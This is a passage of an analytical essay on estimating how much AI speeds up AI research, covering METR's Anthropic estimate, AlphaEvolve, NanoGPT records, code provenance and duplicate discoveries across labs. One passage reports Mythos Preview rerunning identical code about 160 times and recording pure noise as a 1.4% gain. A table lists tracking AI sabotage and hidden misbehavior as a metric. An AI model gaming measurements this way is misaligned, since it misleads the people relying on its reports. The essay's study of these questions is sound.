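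If Anthropic lost its AI tools but kept the chips, its pace would fall from 2 to about 1.5, eliminating half of the acceleration. If it had never had the tools, it would not have bought the extra chips either, and its pace would be 1.2, with 80% of the acceleration missing. So METR's and Tadepalli's figures could both be correct for Anthropic. Tadepalli charitably reads METR as counting the extra compute as an effect of AI, because it was useful only once AI had arrived.

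That reading seems correct for the question of what would have happened without AI assistance, but only if AI was why Anthropic bought the chips. Anthropic also had other reasons to expand, since its revenue was growing quickly and its rivals were buying chips as fast as they could. If it would have expanded its research compute anyway, the compute is a separate cause and AI's share is lower. But Tadepalli's criticism assumes that Anthropic added compute in response to AI uplift, so it would weaken METR's estimate most if that assumption were false.

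In the example, removing the extra compute but keeping the AI tools would lower Anthropic's pace from 2 to about 1.6, whatever the reason for buying the compute. Tadepalli concludes that the case for limiting research compute, as the AI Futures Project has proposed, is stronger than it appears when the faster pace is attributed entirely to AI.

### How forecasters used the finding

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined the doubled pace with the 80% figure and concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2, as above). That put the company five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of a very rapid takeoff.

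Their forecasts concern a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, even if it could have the best people in the world instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly because of the urgency and said there might be modeling errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

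The 1.7x figure depends on the same disputed points as the 80% figure. If the acceleration is 1.4x, as it is when all developers are included, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3 (1.4 ÷ 1.08). The factor is also about 1.3 if the pace did double but experiment compute is held fixed, as in Tadepalli's model. Either change would remove much of the reason to think Anthropic is ahead of the scenario.

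A forecast for 2027 also depends on whether the uplift keeps growing. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't examine that analysis or the reasons for the 80%. Mowshowitz had already expected a large acceleration and changed his forecasts only slightly. He wants Congress to obtain the full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

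## Which improvements can be credited to AI one at a time?

METR's 80% is a single judgment about everything AI did at Anthropic, and readers can't check it. A developer could instead build an estimate that outsiders can check piece by piece, by listing the improvements its AI systems found, measuring how much each one helped, and estimating when people would have found it without AI.

### How AlphaEvolve works

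Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve suits this approach because it produces finished pieces of code with measured gains. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system improves a program by repeated trial and selection. An engineer provides a working program, marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores each version, for example by how fast it runs. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps.

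1. It picks an earlier version of the program from a database, along with a few other good versions as inspiration.
2. Google's Gemini models propose a change to the code. In 2025, a small, fast model supplied most of the ideas and a larger one supplied occasional better ones.
3. The system runs the new version and scores it, starting with quick tests that weed out broken programs.
4. It saves the result in the database, where good versions can inspire later ones.

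The scoring matters because language models often propose changes that sound right but don't work. It also restricts AlphaEvolve to problems a computer can grade, which excludes research that needs a person to carry out the experiment.

One of AlphaEvolve's first uses at Google was data-center scheduling, which means choosing a machine for each waiting job. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, so poor choices waste computing power. AlphaEvolve found a formula a few lines long that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google confirmed this figure after deployment, so the gain itself is well established.

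AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a low-level program that runs one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for splitting each multiplication into smaller blocks. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time before the change, so even reducing its running time to zero could not have saved much more than 5%.

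### What a 1% saving is worth

Suppose algorithms improve sixfold a year, so that a given result needs a sixth of the computing power it needed a year earlier. A 1% saving is then worth

ln(1/0.99) / ln(6) = 0.0056 years, or about two days of progress.

At the threefold rate in Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, this improvement is worth a little over three days. The scheduling formula is worth about the same, since computing power that triples every year grows by 0.7% in just over two days.

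Both improvements were probably worthwhile, since 1% of the cost of training a frontier model is a lot of money. But it would take about 178 savings of 1% to equal one year of sixfold progress. An AI system that found one such saving a month would account for less than a tenth of the year's progress, even if people would never have found any of them otherwise.

### AlphaEvolve's successors

A year later, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The system had also taken two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Outside customers also had access, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

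Other developers have built similar tools. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Meta's system, which its engineers describe in *KernelEvolve* (2025), writes kernels for the models that choose which advertisements to show. It cut development time from weeks to hours, and its kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as the baselines. That figure isn't comparable to Google's 23%, because it was the best case against baselines written in PyTorch, a general-purpose toolkit, while Google's was an average against a rule that specialists had tuned. Faster advertising models also do little for frontier language models.

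By July 2026, general-purpose models were doing this kind of work. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a small model that guesses several words ahead for the main model to check. This made generating text more than 15% more efficient, which lowers the cost of running the model but not of training it. A 15% gain in training efficiency would be worth about four weeks of progress at a rate of sixfold a year.

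The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. That could matter more than any kernel, but it's hard to include in a list of improvements because Sol's contribution depends on how well and how quickly people would have done the same job.

### Gain multiplied by delay avoided

The two-day figure credits AlphaEvolve with the whole saving, as though nobody else would ever have found it. If Google's engineers would have found the same rule three months later, AlphaEvolve gave Google three months of a 1% saving. After that, Google would have had the saving anyway. The counterfactual value of a discovery is therefore

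value = gain × delay avoided

where the delay avoided is the time between the AI's discovery and the moment when the lab would otherwise have had the same improvement, whether from its own staff or from a rival.

The kernel shows how much the answer depends on the delay. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering effort with days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the engineering effort at weeks. The table assumes that Google is always training a model.

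| If people would have found the rule | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks later | 5 hours |
| 3 months later | 22 hours |
| Not before the kernel was obsolete, 18 months later | 5.5 days |

The last row is roughly the most that this discovery could be worth. Meta's engineers say that new generations of chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and make old kernel optimizations useless. So even an improvement that nobody else would have found is useful only for a limited time.

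The time an improvement would have taken engineers to make can differ from how much later it would have arrived without AI. If every kernel engineer was busy with more urgent work, a three-month job might have waited a year. If a team had already done half of it, the delay would have been six weeks. To estimate the delay, a lab could ask its engineers what they were planning to work on, preferably before the AI system makes its discovery.

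Some of AI's discoveries would have been made almost as soon without it. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that removing them was safe. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that design tools used later in the process caught the same problem independently, so the chip would have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. In 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said a circuit from AlphaEvolve was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the next generation of chips. He didn't say whether the later tools would have found that one too.

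At the other extreme, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. People might well have taken decades more to find it. But Novikov and colleagues did not list it among the improvements to Google's own systems, and since it brought no gain in training, multiplying that gain by even a long delay gives zero.

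### The NanoGPT records

Nobody can observe the delay a discovery avoided, but a public competition at least shows how fast people were improving things before they used AI. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips of a set type. METR (2026) published a study of it in April. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. This 31-fold speedup is about 6.5-fold a year, so a 1% improvement equals about two days of progress here as well.

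METR's researcher went through the code behind every record with help from Claude Code, judging how deep each idea was and where it came from. Most of the progress came from ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate, which together made training about 21 times as fast. Methods that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, methods they adapted by 3.0, and ideas they invented by 1.6.

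Four of the records credit both a person and an AI agent. Among other things, the agents made better use of the chips' memory and combined several operations into one kernel. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. One of the agents, Station, also found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

Four records out of 77 is 5%, so if those four were of typical size, AI's share of the speedup would be about 5% on a logarithmic scale. By August there was a fifth AI record, and Cunningham and Rush (2026) judged in METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* that the five had contributed a fairly small share of the total. METR points out that the first four looked much like recent human records, and that four is too few to tell whether agents have shallower ideas than people.

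Unlike a lab's internal list, these records let outsiders run the code from before and after each change and measure the gain themselves. Outsiders can also start agents from an old record and time how long the agents take to match what people did next. METR suggests this test, which would come close to measuring the delay avoided. The main risk is that the agents' training data already includes the later records. Starting from the newest record avoids the most direct form of this problem, but then there is no human progress to compare with until people catch up.

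The public records have gaps that a lab could fill from its own logs. They include only successes, so an agent that failed a thousand times before setting a record looks the same as one that succeeded immediately. METR also doesn't know how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them. Contestants don't have to report using AI. New records began to arrive more regularly in September 2025, and Cunningham and Rush think it conceivable that unreported AI help was part of the reason.

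Cunningham and Rush also looked for an acceleration in seven public histories of improvements to algorithms, including NanoGPT, and found no clear one by August 2026. The chess program Stockfish, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no acceleration. Only one change to Stockfish was credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster. If AI were regularly finding improvements years before people would have, progress in these histories should have accelerated. Cunningham and Rush call the result something of a puzzle, given how easily AI systems seemed to be setting optimization records. One possible explanation is that labs are making similar discoveries and keeping them secret, in which case we can't learn much about progress inside the labs from the public histories.

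### The Mythos Preview claims that shrank

Anthropic struggled to assign credit even though it had internal logs and could interview everyone involved. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, reconstructing the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

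Anthropic didn't publish the number of claims or the size of any contribution. It acknowledged some selection bias, because it had investigated only claims of success. Contributions that sound impressive enough to investigate will tend to look smaller afterward, and nobody looked for cases where staff had given the model too little credit.

I think AI should get some credit for carrying out a person's plan, since this can avoid a long delay even when the idea was entirely human. A list of only the ideas AI came up with would leave this work out. Crediting AI with the whole discovery would also be wrong, since the model would have had nothing to test without the researcher.

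Credit for AlphaEvolve's results is shared in the same way. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. A company that reports an AI system did months of work in two days may not be counting this kind of preparation.

A measured gain may not even be real. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded 7.473 as a new best, an apparent improvement of 1.4% that was entirely noise. A lab that let its models report their own gains could collect many false improvements like this one.

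An improvement in a test may also not carry over to a frontier model. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open safety problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it would improve Anthropic's products much less than it improved the test results.

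Outside testers tried a more controlled way of estimating the delay. They gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while the older Opus 4.6 found two. They estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to find and implement the same four. A lab could build a set of such problems from its own past research, for which it already knows how long people took. The method probably favors AI, because the testers' problem had a clear goal and quick feedback, which much of AI research lacks.

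### When a list gives a useful bound

Most of AI's work in a lab would not appear on a list of discoveries. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs began crashing. Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two or three days of work. If the crashes had kept, say, a tenth of the company's training from running for two more days, preventing that would be worth the same as 20 days of AlphaEvolve's 1% saving.

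Software security shows how large the uncredited part might be. Cunningham and Rush found that by August 2026, Microsoft was disclosing flaws in its software at about 2.5 times the previous year's rate. AI was credited in any way for only 26 of the 1,927 flaws disclosed that year, or 1.3%. Microsoft has linked the growing volume of reports to AI helping defenders find problems. Some of the rise may come from companies spending more on conventional searches, but counting only the flaws credited to AI would almost certainly understate its effect.

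Lists of discoveries therefore understate AI's contribution by leaving out this diffuse help, and overstate it by giving AI full credit for things people would soon have found. A developer can correct the overstatement by including only gains it has confirmed in real use and assuming that, without AI, people would have found each one after the shortest plausible delay. It also has to subtract the computing power spent on the search and count each saving only once. Unless AI also wasted much of the staff's time, the result is a lower bound on AI's contribution, because it omits the help that nobody listed.

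The bound is useful when it is large. Suppose a lab's algorithms improve sixfold in a year, and the improvements on its list that people would not have found within that year combine to a 1.5x gain. AI is then responsible for at least 23% of the year's algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 6), and calculating this doesn't require guessing how much time AI saved. If those improvements combine to only a 1.02x gain, the bound is 1%, but the true share could still be half.

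A list of improvements credited to AI can't on its own give an upper bound on how much progress is due to AI, because AI may also have sped up the advances that people made themselves, including those behind Mythos Preview.

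## Can records show which work came from AI?

AI help often leaves a record even when nobody lists it as a discovery. When an agent fixes a bug, it leaves a log of its session, and the fix enters the company's code with a date and an author. A record of whether a person or an AI produced a piece of code, an experiment or an idea is called provenance. A developer that collects provenance automatically doesn't have to ask staff months later what the AI did, as Anthropic had to when it checked Mythos Preview's reported discoveries. Automatic collection works fairly well for code, less well for experiments and badly for ideas.

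### Labels on code

Programmers save their work in commits, which are bundles of changes with a short message and an author's name. Coding agents can label the commits they make. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as a co-author to the message, and some other agents commit from their own accounts.

Users can easily change or remove these labels. Claude Code lets them replace its label with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its label off (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, *Agent or Human*, 2026). Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases, so a jump in labeled commits may only reflect a new setting. Among projects that give agents written rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting AI and 3.5% require it, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026). One person's habits can also dominate the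 data. In a project that *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined, half of the year's commits disclosed AI use, and one maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

The count also depends on where researchers look. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. OpenAI's Codex made the most pull requests of any agent but was almost absent from the commit records.

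An AI company can require its own staff to label AI-assisted work, which solves much of this problem. But a label on a whole commit is crude, since it looks the same whether the agent wrote a thousand lines or corrected a typo. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a project that asks contributors to choose among three levels of AI involvement, from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written.

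### Logs that follow each line

Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, records authorship while a coding agent works. After each of the agent's edits, the tool compares the files with its previous snapshot and marks the new lines as AI-written. Lines that a person changes between the agent's turns count as human-written. When the programmer commits the work, the tool attaches a note that links each line to the session that produced it. It also updates the notes when programmers combine or rearrange commits, which would otherwise separate the notes from the code. Code that someone copies from a chat window and pastes in by hand would presumably still count as human-written.

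Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft of a common format that would let one company's tools read another's records. It gives each range of lines one of four labels: human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both AI code that a person edited and a person's code that AI edited, so it can't show who did most of the work. Cursor lets toolmakers decide how to handle rearranged commits. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a format that adds a replayable record of the session, so an analyst could see what the person asked for as well as what the agent wrote.

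### Guessing from the code itself

Without labels or logs, researchers have to infer authorship from style. In *Who is using AI to code*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions (blocks of code that each do one job) and applied it to more than 30 million commits on the code-hosting site GitHub.

The classifier needed examples of code known to be written by a human or by AI. In their 2025 preprint, Daniotti and colleagues say they took human examples from 2018, before AI coding tools, and from two existing test sets. To get AI examples, they had one model describe each human function in words and another write a new function from the description. On examples not used in training, the classifier rated a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one about 96% of the time.

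They then corrected the total for the remaining mistakes:

AI's share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of human functions that the classifier wrongly flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of AI functions that it catches. Suppose the classifier flags 30% of all functions, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a true-positive rate of 90%. AI's share of all functions is then (30% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%), or 25%. If people have since started to write more like AI, and the false-positive rate has risen to 15%, AI's share is only 20%. This is a realistic worry, because Horikawa and colleagues found that human commits changed noticeably between 2021 and 2026, though some of those commits probably contain unlabeled AI work.

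The correction works for averages but can't identify which functions AI wrote. Horikawa and colleagues tested that harder task on 2.7 million commits with the labels hidden. Their best detector ranked a random agent commit above a random human one 86% of the time. But because agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, most of those it flagged were human. In a typical batch of 1,000, it flagged about 88 commits, of which agents had made 29, and missed another 30 agent commits. The detector relied mostly on long messages and large changes. When the researchers compared commits of similar size, its success rate for Claude Code fell to 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

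An AI lab would have the opposite problem. If agents made 800 of every 1,000 commits and the error rates stayed the same, nearly every flagged commit would be the work of AI, but so would about 400 of the roughly 590 unflagged commits.

Detectors also performed poorly in other tests. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) found them "far below practical usability", especially on unfamiliar programming languages and on code that people and AI had written together. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) reports that the false-alarm rate in the worst language was about ten times the overall rate. A developer that wants to know whether people or AI wrote its code should record this when the code is written.

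### Anthropic's 80% and 90%

Anthropic keeps records of which code came from Claude. In May 2026, it could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code merged to production. That share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code, much of which staff may never merge.

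Anthropic gives two more reasons in a footnote why the 80% is conservative. Its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that ordinary software generates automatically. For example, if the system credits Claude with 80 of 100 merged lines and misses 4 more, software generates 8, and people type 8, then Claude wrote 84 of the 92 lines written by Claude or people, or 91%.

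The eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024 suggests that these omissions are substantial. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything a typical engineer merged in 2024. But engineers with coding agents probably don't type more code than they did before. If so, Claude and automatic generation must account for at least 87.5% of the code. This is only a rough check, because the two figures don't cover exactly the same people and dates, but it makes the leaders' estimate more believable.

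Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's statement that AI generates 50% of new code at Google, but warn that companies may attribute code to AI in different ways. Google's staff could be using AI less than Anthropic's, or the two companies could be counting differently.

Even a perfect figure for the share of code written by AI would not show how much faster the engineers work. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. A reader replied that good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of the code they commit, and expected the engineers to be at least four times as productive. Both could accept the 90% figure, because they disagree about how much the code is worth and whether people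 would have written it without AI.

### Who ran the experiment?

Experiments leave records because they have to be submitted to a computing cluster. A run log normally contains the settings, start time, chips used and results. It could also contain the account that launched the run, but an agent may launch a run that a person designed, or the reverse. A lab would therefore need to record who designed each run as well as who launched it.

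| Step | What software could record | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the run | The chat or document where it first appears | Earlier chats and conversations in person |
| Configuring it | Who wrote the code and each setting | Settings that a person dictated to an agent |
| Launching it | The account that submitted the job | Whether anyone read the plan before approving it |
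| Interpreting it | Who wrote the summary and chose the next run | Whether the person who signed off checked the data |

Even with all four, a log of individual runs can misrepresent a project. When Anthropic had agents investigate whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, the agents designed every experiment in 800 cumulative hours of work, but people had chosen the problem and created the scoring rubric. Such a log would show AI at nearly every step and leave out the human decisions that determined what the agents were trying to achieve.

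Complete session records can also be used to test what a different decision-maker would have done. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed its models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the answer from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, the figure was 64%.

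Anthropic had picked moments where the person could have done better. On 127 other moments, where the person's next move was already strong, the models beat it only about 20% of the time. A lab could measure AI's contribution more accurately by replaying a random sample of decisions and having people judge some of them. It would still have to estimate how much time each better decision saved.

### One idea, three ways to give credit

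Ideas are the hardest to trace to AI. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes that programmers add their prompts, the model's responses and the AI's role to each commit, with "design" and "analysis" among the possible roles. This would record ideas that came up while the agent was writing the code, but many ideas come up elsewhere.

Suppose a researcher notices that training becomes unstable whenever the data switches from web pages to computer code. She asks an AI model for possible causes, and it lists six. The fourth is that the learning rate, which sets how strongly the model being trained adjusts to each batch of data, is too high just after the switch. She reads the list and goes back to other work.

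Three weeks later, over lunch, she suggests that a colleague try lowering the learning rate at each switch. She believes the idea is her own. The colleague gives the idea to an agent, which writes 400 lines of code and launches 12 runs. The version the colleague asked for has no effect, but the agent also tries keeping the rate low for longer, which cuts the compute needed for training by 2%. The colleague checks the result and merges the change.

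The commit label credits AI with the code, and the run log lists the colleague as the proposer. The original chat is still on a server, but nothing connects it to the change. Even someone who found it could defend any of these conclusions:

- **AI deserves nearly all the credit.** It stated the idea first, wrote every line and found the setting that worked.
- **People deserve most of it.** The researcher noticed the problem and asked a good question, then picked one of six guesses, and her colleague decided that it was worth the chips.
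- **They deserve equal shares.** People found the problem and chose what to test, while AI supplied the explanation and carried out the test.

Better records would not settle this, because all three conclusions fit the same events. It is also unclear how far back to trace a contribution. The model may have learned about the learning rate from another lab's paper, and Cursor explicitly excludes the influence of training data from its format. The records may also be skewed, because researchers may want to understate AI's role to protect their reputations, as Chan and colleagues point out.

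### Authorship and cause

None of the three conclusions depends on what would have happened without the AI, which is a more serious problem for determining how much progress is due to AI.

Suppose the team had already scheduled a review of its learning rates for the week after the change. In that case, AI brought the 2% saving forward by only one week, even though it wrote all the code. If nobody would have thought of the learning rate for another six months, AI brought the saving forward by about 26 weeks, so its help was worth about 26 times as much. Most of that value came from one sentence in a chat, and the value would have been nearly as large if people had written all the code by hand.

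AI can write a large share of public code without increasing output by nearly as much. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. If people had still written as many functions themselves, the AI-written ones would have raised the total by 41% (1 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.41). Daniotti and colleagues estimate that output actually rose by 3.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because they measured output by the number of commits, and an AI-assisted commit may contain more code. But most of the AI-written functions probably replaced ones that people would have written themselves. That may have saved those people time, which they could have spent on things that never appear on GitHub.

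### Which measurements would better records improve?

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects on progress and human oversight. Six depend on records of what AI did or was allowed to do.

| Metric | What the company would record | Feasibility, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's role each time staff approve a training run, a release or a division of compute | Low to moderate |
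| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including directing and checking AI | Moderate |
| Defects in AI's work | Which outputs AI produced, who reviewed them and what was wrong | Low to moderate |
| Subversion incidents | Cases where AI tried to sabotage research or hide misbehavior | Low to moderate |
| Use of compute | The purpose of each computing job, including running agents | Moderate to high |
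| AI permissions | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each one needs | Moderate to high |

These metrics mostly measure how much of the work AI does and how closely people supervise it. Chan and colleagues warn that if one human task, such as setting the research direction, is still a bottleneck, a lab could look highly automated in the records even though its research has barely sped up. Automating that last task could speed up research enormously while hardly changing the records.

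Combined with other methods, though, the records would replace some important guesses with measurements. Kwa's conversion from code to researcher uplift assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. A company with time records from before it adopted agents could use the real number instead. The compute records would show whether experiment compute grew unusually fast, which Tadepalli and METR disagree about.

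These records would also improve estimates of time saved. Git AI is designed to show how much AI-written code survives review and stays in use, so an analyst could exclude code that was soon deleted and subtract the time people spent repairing the rest. In a staged rollout, line-by-line records would show how much of a late team's code came from other teams' agents. A simple comparison of early and late teams ignores this exposure. A lab that logged every AI suggestion could count failures as well as discoveries, instead of investigating only the successes staff reported.

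Records would help least in explaining a bend in the capability trend. They could show roughly when AI-assisted work entered each model, and so whether it came early enough to have caused the bend, but a model's score can't be divided into human and AI contributions.

None of these records shows when people would have done the same work without AI. A lab could collect guesses in its run logs. Before each experiment starts, the person responsible would write down when the team would have run it without AI, or that it never would have. People would often be wrong, but they would be guessing before they knew whether the idea had worked. During a staged rollout of a new agent, the lab could also check some of the guesses by seeing when the teams still waiting for it ran similar experiments.

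## Would other labs have made the same advances anyway?

A team that guesses when it would have run an experiment without AI is only guessing about its own plans. If a rival would have published the same result sooner, AI gained the team less time than the guess suggests, and it may have gained the whole field almost none. An estimate of AI's contribution therefore has to specify whose progress it covers and which labs lose their AI. There are three possible questions:

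- How fast would this lab have progressed if it alone had lacked AI assistance?
- How fast would the whole field have progressed if only this lab had lacked it?
- How fast would the field have progressed if no lab had used it?

### Two labs looking for the same method

Suppose labs A and B are working separately toward the same training method. With AI, A finds it in 12 months and B in 13. Without AI, A would take 24 months and B 26.

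| Labs with AI | A has the method | B has the method | The field first has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Month 12 | Month 13 | Month 12 |
| Only B | Month 24 | Month 13 | Month 13 |
| Only A | Month 12 | Month 26 | Month 12 |
| Neither | Month 24 | Month 26 | Month 24 |

Each lab's position in the race depends heavily on AI. Lab A leads Lab B by one month when both have AI. If only A lost its AI, it would trail by 11 months, but the field would be delayed by only one month. If only B lost its AI, the field would not be delayed at all. If both lost it, the field would be delayed by a year.

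This is why we can't add up the labs' own estimates. Lab A could truthfully report that AI saved it 12 months, and Lab B could truthfully report 13. A government that added these figures would credit AI with saving 25 months, although the field got the method only 12 months sooner. We would make the opposite error if we imagined removing one lab's AI at a time and added up the delays to the field, which total only one month. Each lab's AI looks nearly unnecessary because the other lab, using its own AI, would still have got the method at most a month later.

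The Shapley value would divide the 12 months into 6.5 for A's AI and 5.5 for B's. That is a reasonable way to share the credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if either lab stopped using AI.

If labs A and B had been looking for different methods, removing A's AI would have delayed A's method by a year for everyone, because B would not have found it sooner. How much one lab's AI matters to the field therefore depends on how often labs make the same advances.

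### How often people make the same discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, by Newton and Leibniz. They argued that such advances become nearly inevitable once the knowledge they build on exists.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, examined 264 cases in 1961. Two people or teams had made the same discovery in 179 of them, three in 51 and four in 17. About a fifth of the repeats came within a year, but about a third were ten or more years apart. The long gaps matter because the value of a discovery depends on how much sooner it came than it otherwise would have. An AI system that finds something ten years before anyone else would have is very useful, even if the discovery was inevitable.

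Neither list shows how common duplication is, because neither counts the discoveries that only one person made. Merton thought someone else would have made many of those if the first discoverer hadn't published, since researchers usually drop a problem when they see someone else's solution.

In a simple model that the historian Derek de Solla Price offered in 1963, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, 368 apples are chosen by nobody, 368 by one person, 184 by two, 61 by three and 15 by four. The last three numbers are close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. In the model, 632 people choose an apple that someone else also chooses, so removing any one person usually wouldn't reduce the number of apples the group gets.

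The close match is weak evidence that real science works this way, because we can't test the model's predictions about single discoveries with Merton's data. Still, the model shows that chance alone can produce frequent duplication if enough people are looking.

In a survey of American academics that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, roughly six in ten said that someone else had published their result first at least once. The share of discoveries that someone else published first must be lower, because the six in ten include scientists who had this happen only once.

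The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had a cleaner way to find cases where two teams made the same discovery. Biologists submit the protein structures they work out to a shared database, which records the date and can keep the details confidential until the paper appears. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that were about to publish the same structure, including those that lost the race. The losers were only slightly less likely to publish than the winners. But these teams had nearly finished, and a team that loses at an earlier stage may leave no record.

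AI labs' work probably overlaps more than that of scientists in general. The labs read the same papers, compete on many of the same benchmarks and recruit from the same small group of people. But there are only a few leading labs, so an unusual idea is less likely to be discovered a second time.

### Reasoning models at several developers

With reasoning models, several labs made the same advance before AI agents could do much of the research. OpenAI released the first one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and five other developers released theirs within six months.

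| Developer | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 12, 2024 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 28, 2024 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | January 20, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 |

DeepSeek released its full R1 model on the same day that another Chinese company released Kimi k1.5. Both companies had found that fairly simple reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, could teach it to reason without the elaborate search procedures that many researchers had expected to need.

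These projects were not fully independent. OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning made its model reason better, and that performance kept improving with more of it. Other labs could infer that the approach was worth a lot of computing power, even though OpenAI kept the details secret. Some of them might otherwise have taken a year or more to commit that much. The release dates, about ten weeks apart, therefore give only a lower bound on how much sooner the field had a reasoning model because of OpenAI.

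Release dates also don't reliably show which lab was ahead. A lab can have a working method for months before it releases a product, and some of these models were much weaker than others.

### Two AI systems refute the same hypothesis

By 2026 AI systems were duplicating each other's discoveries. The clearest case involves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two computer scientists proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can each be set to true or false so that a set of conditions, each involving three of the variables, all hold. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

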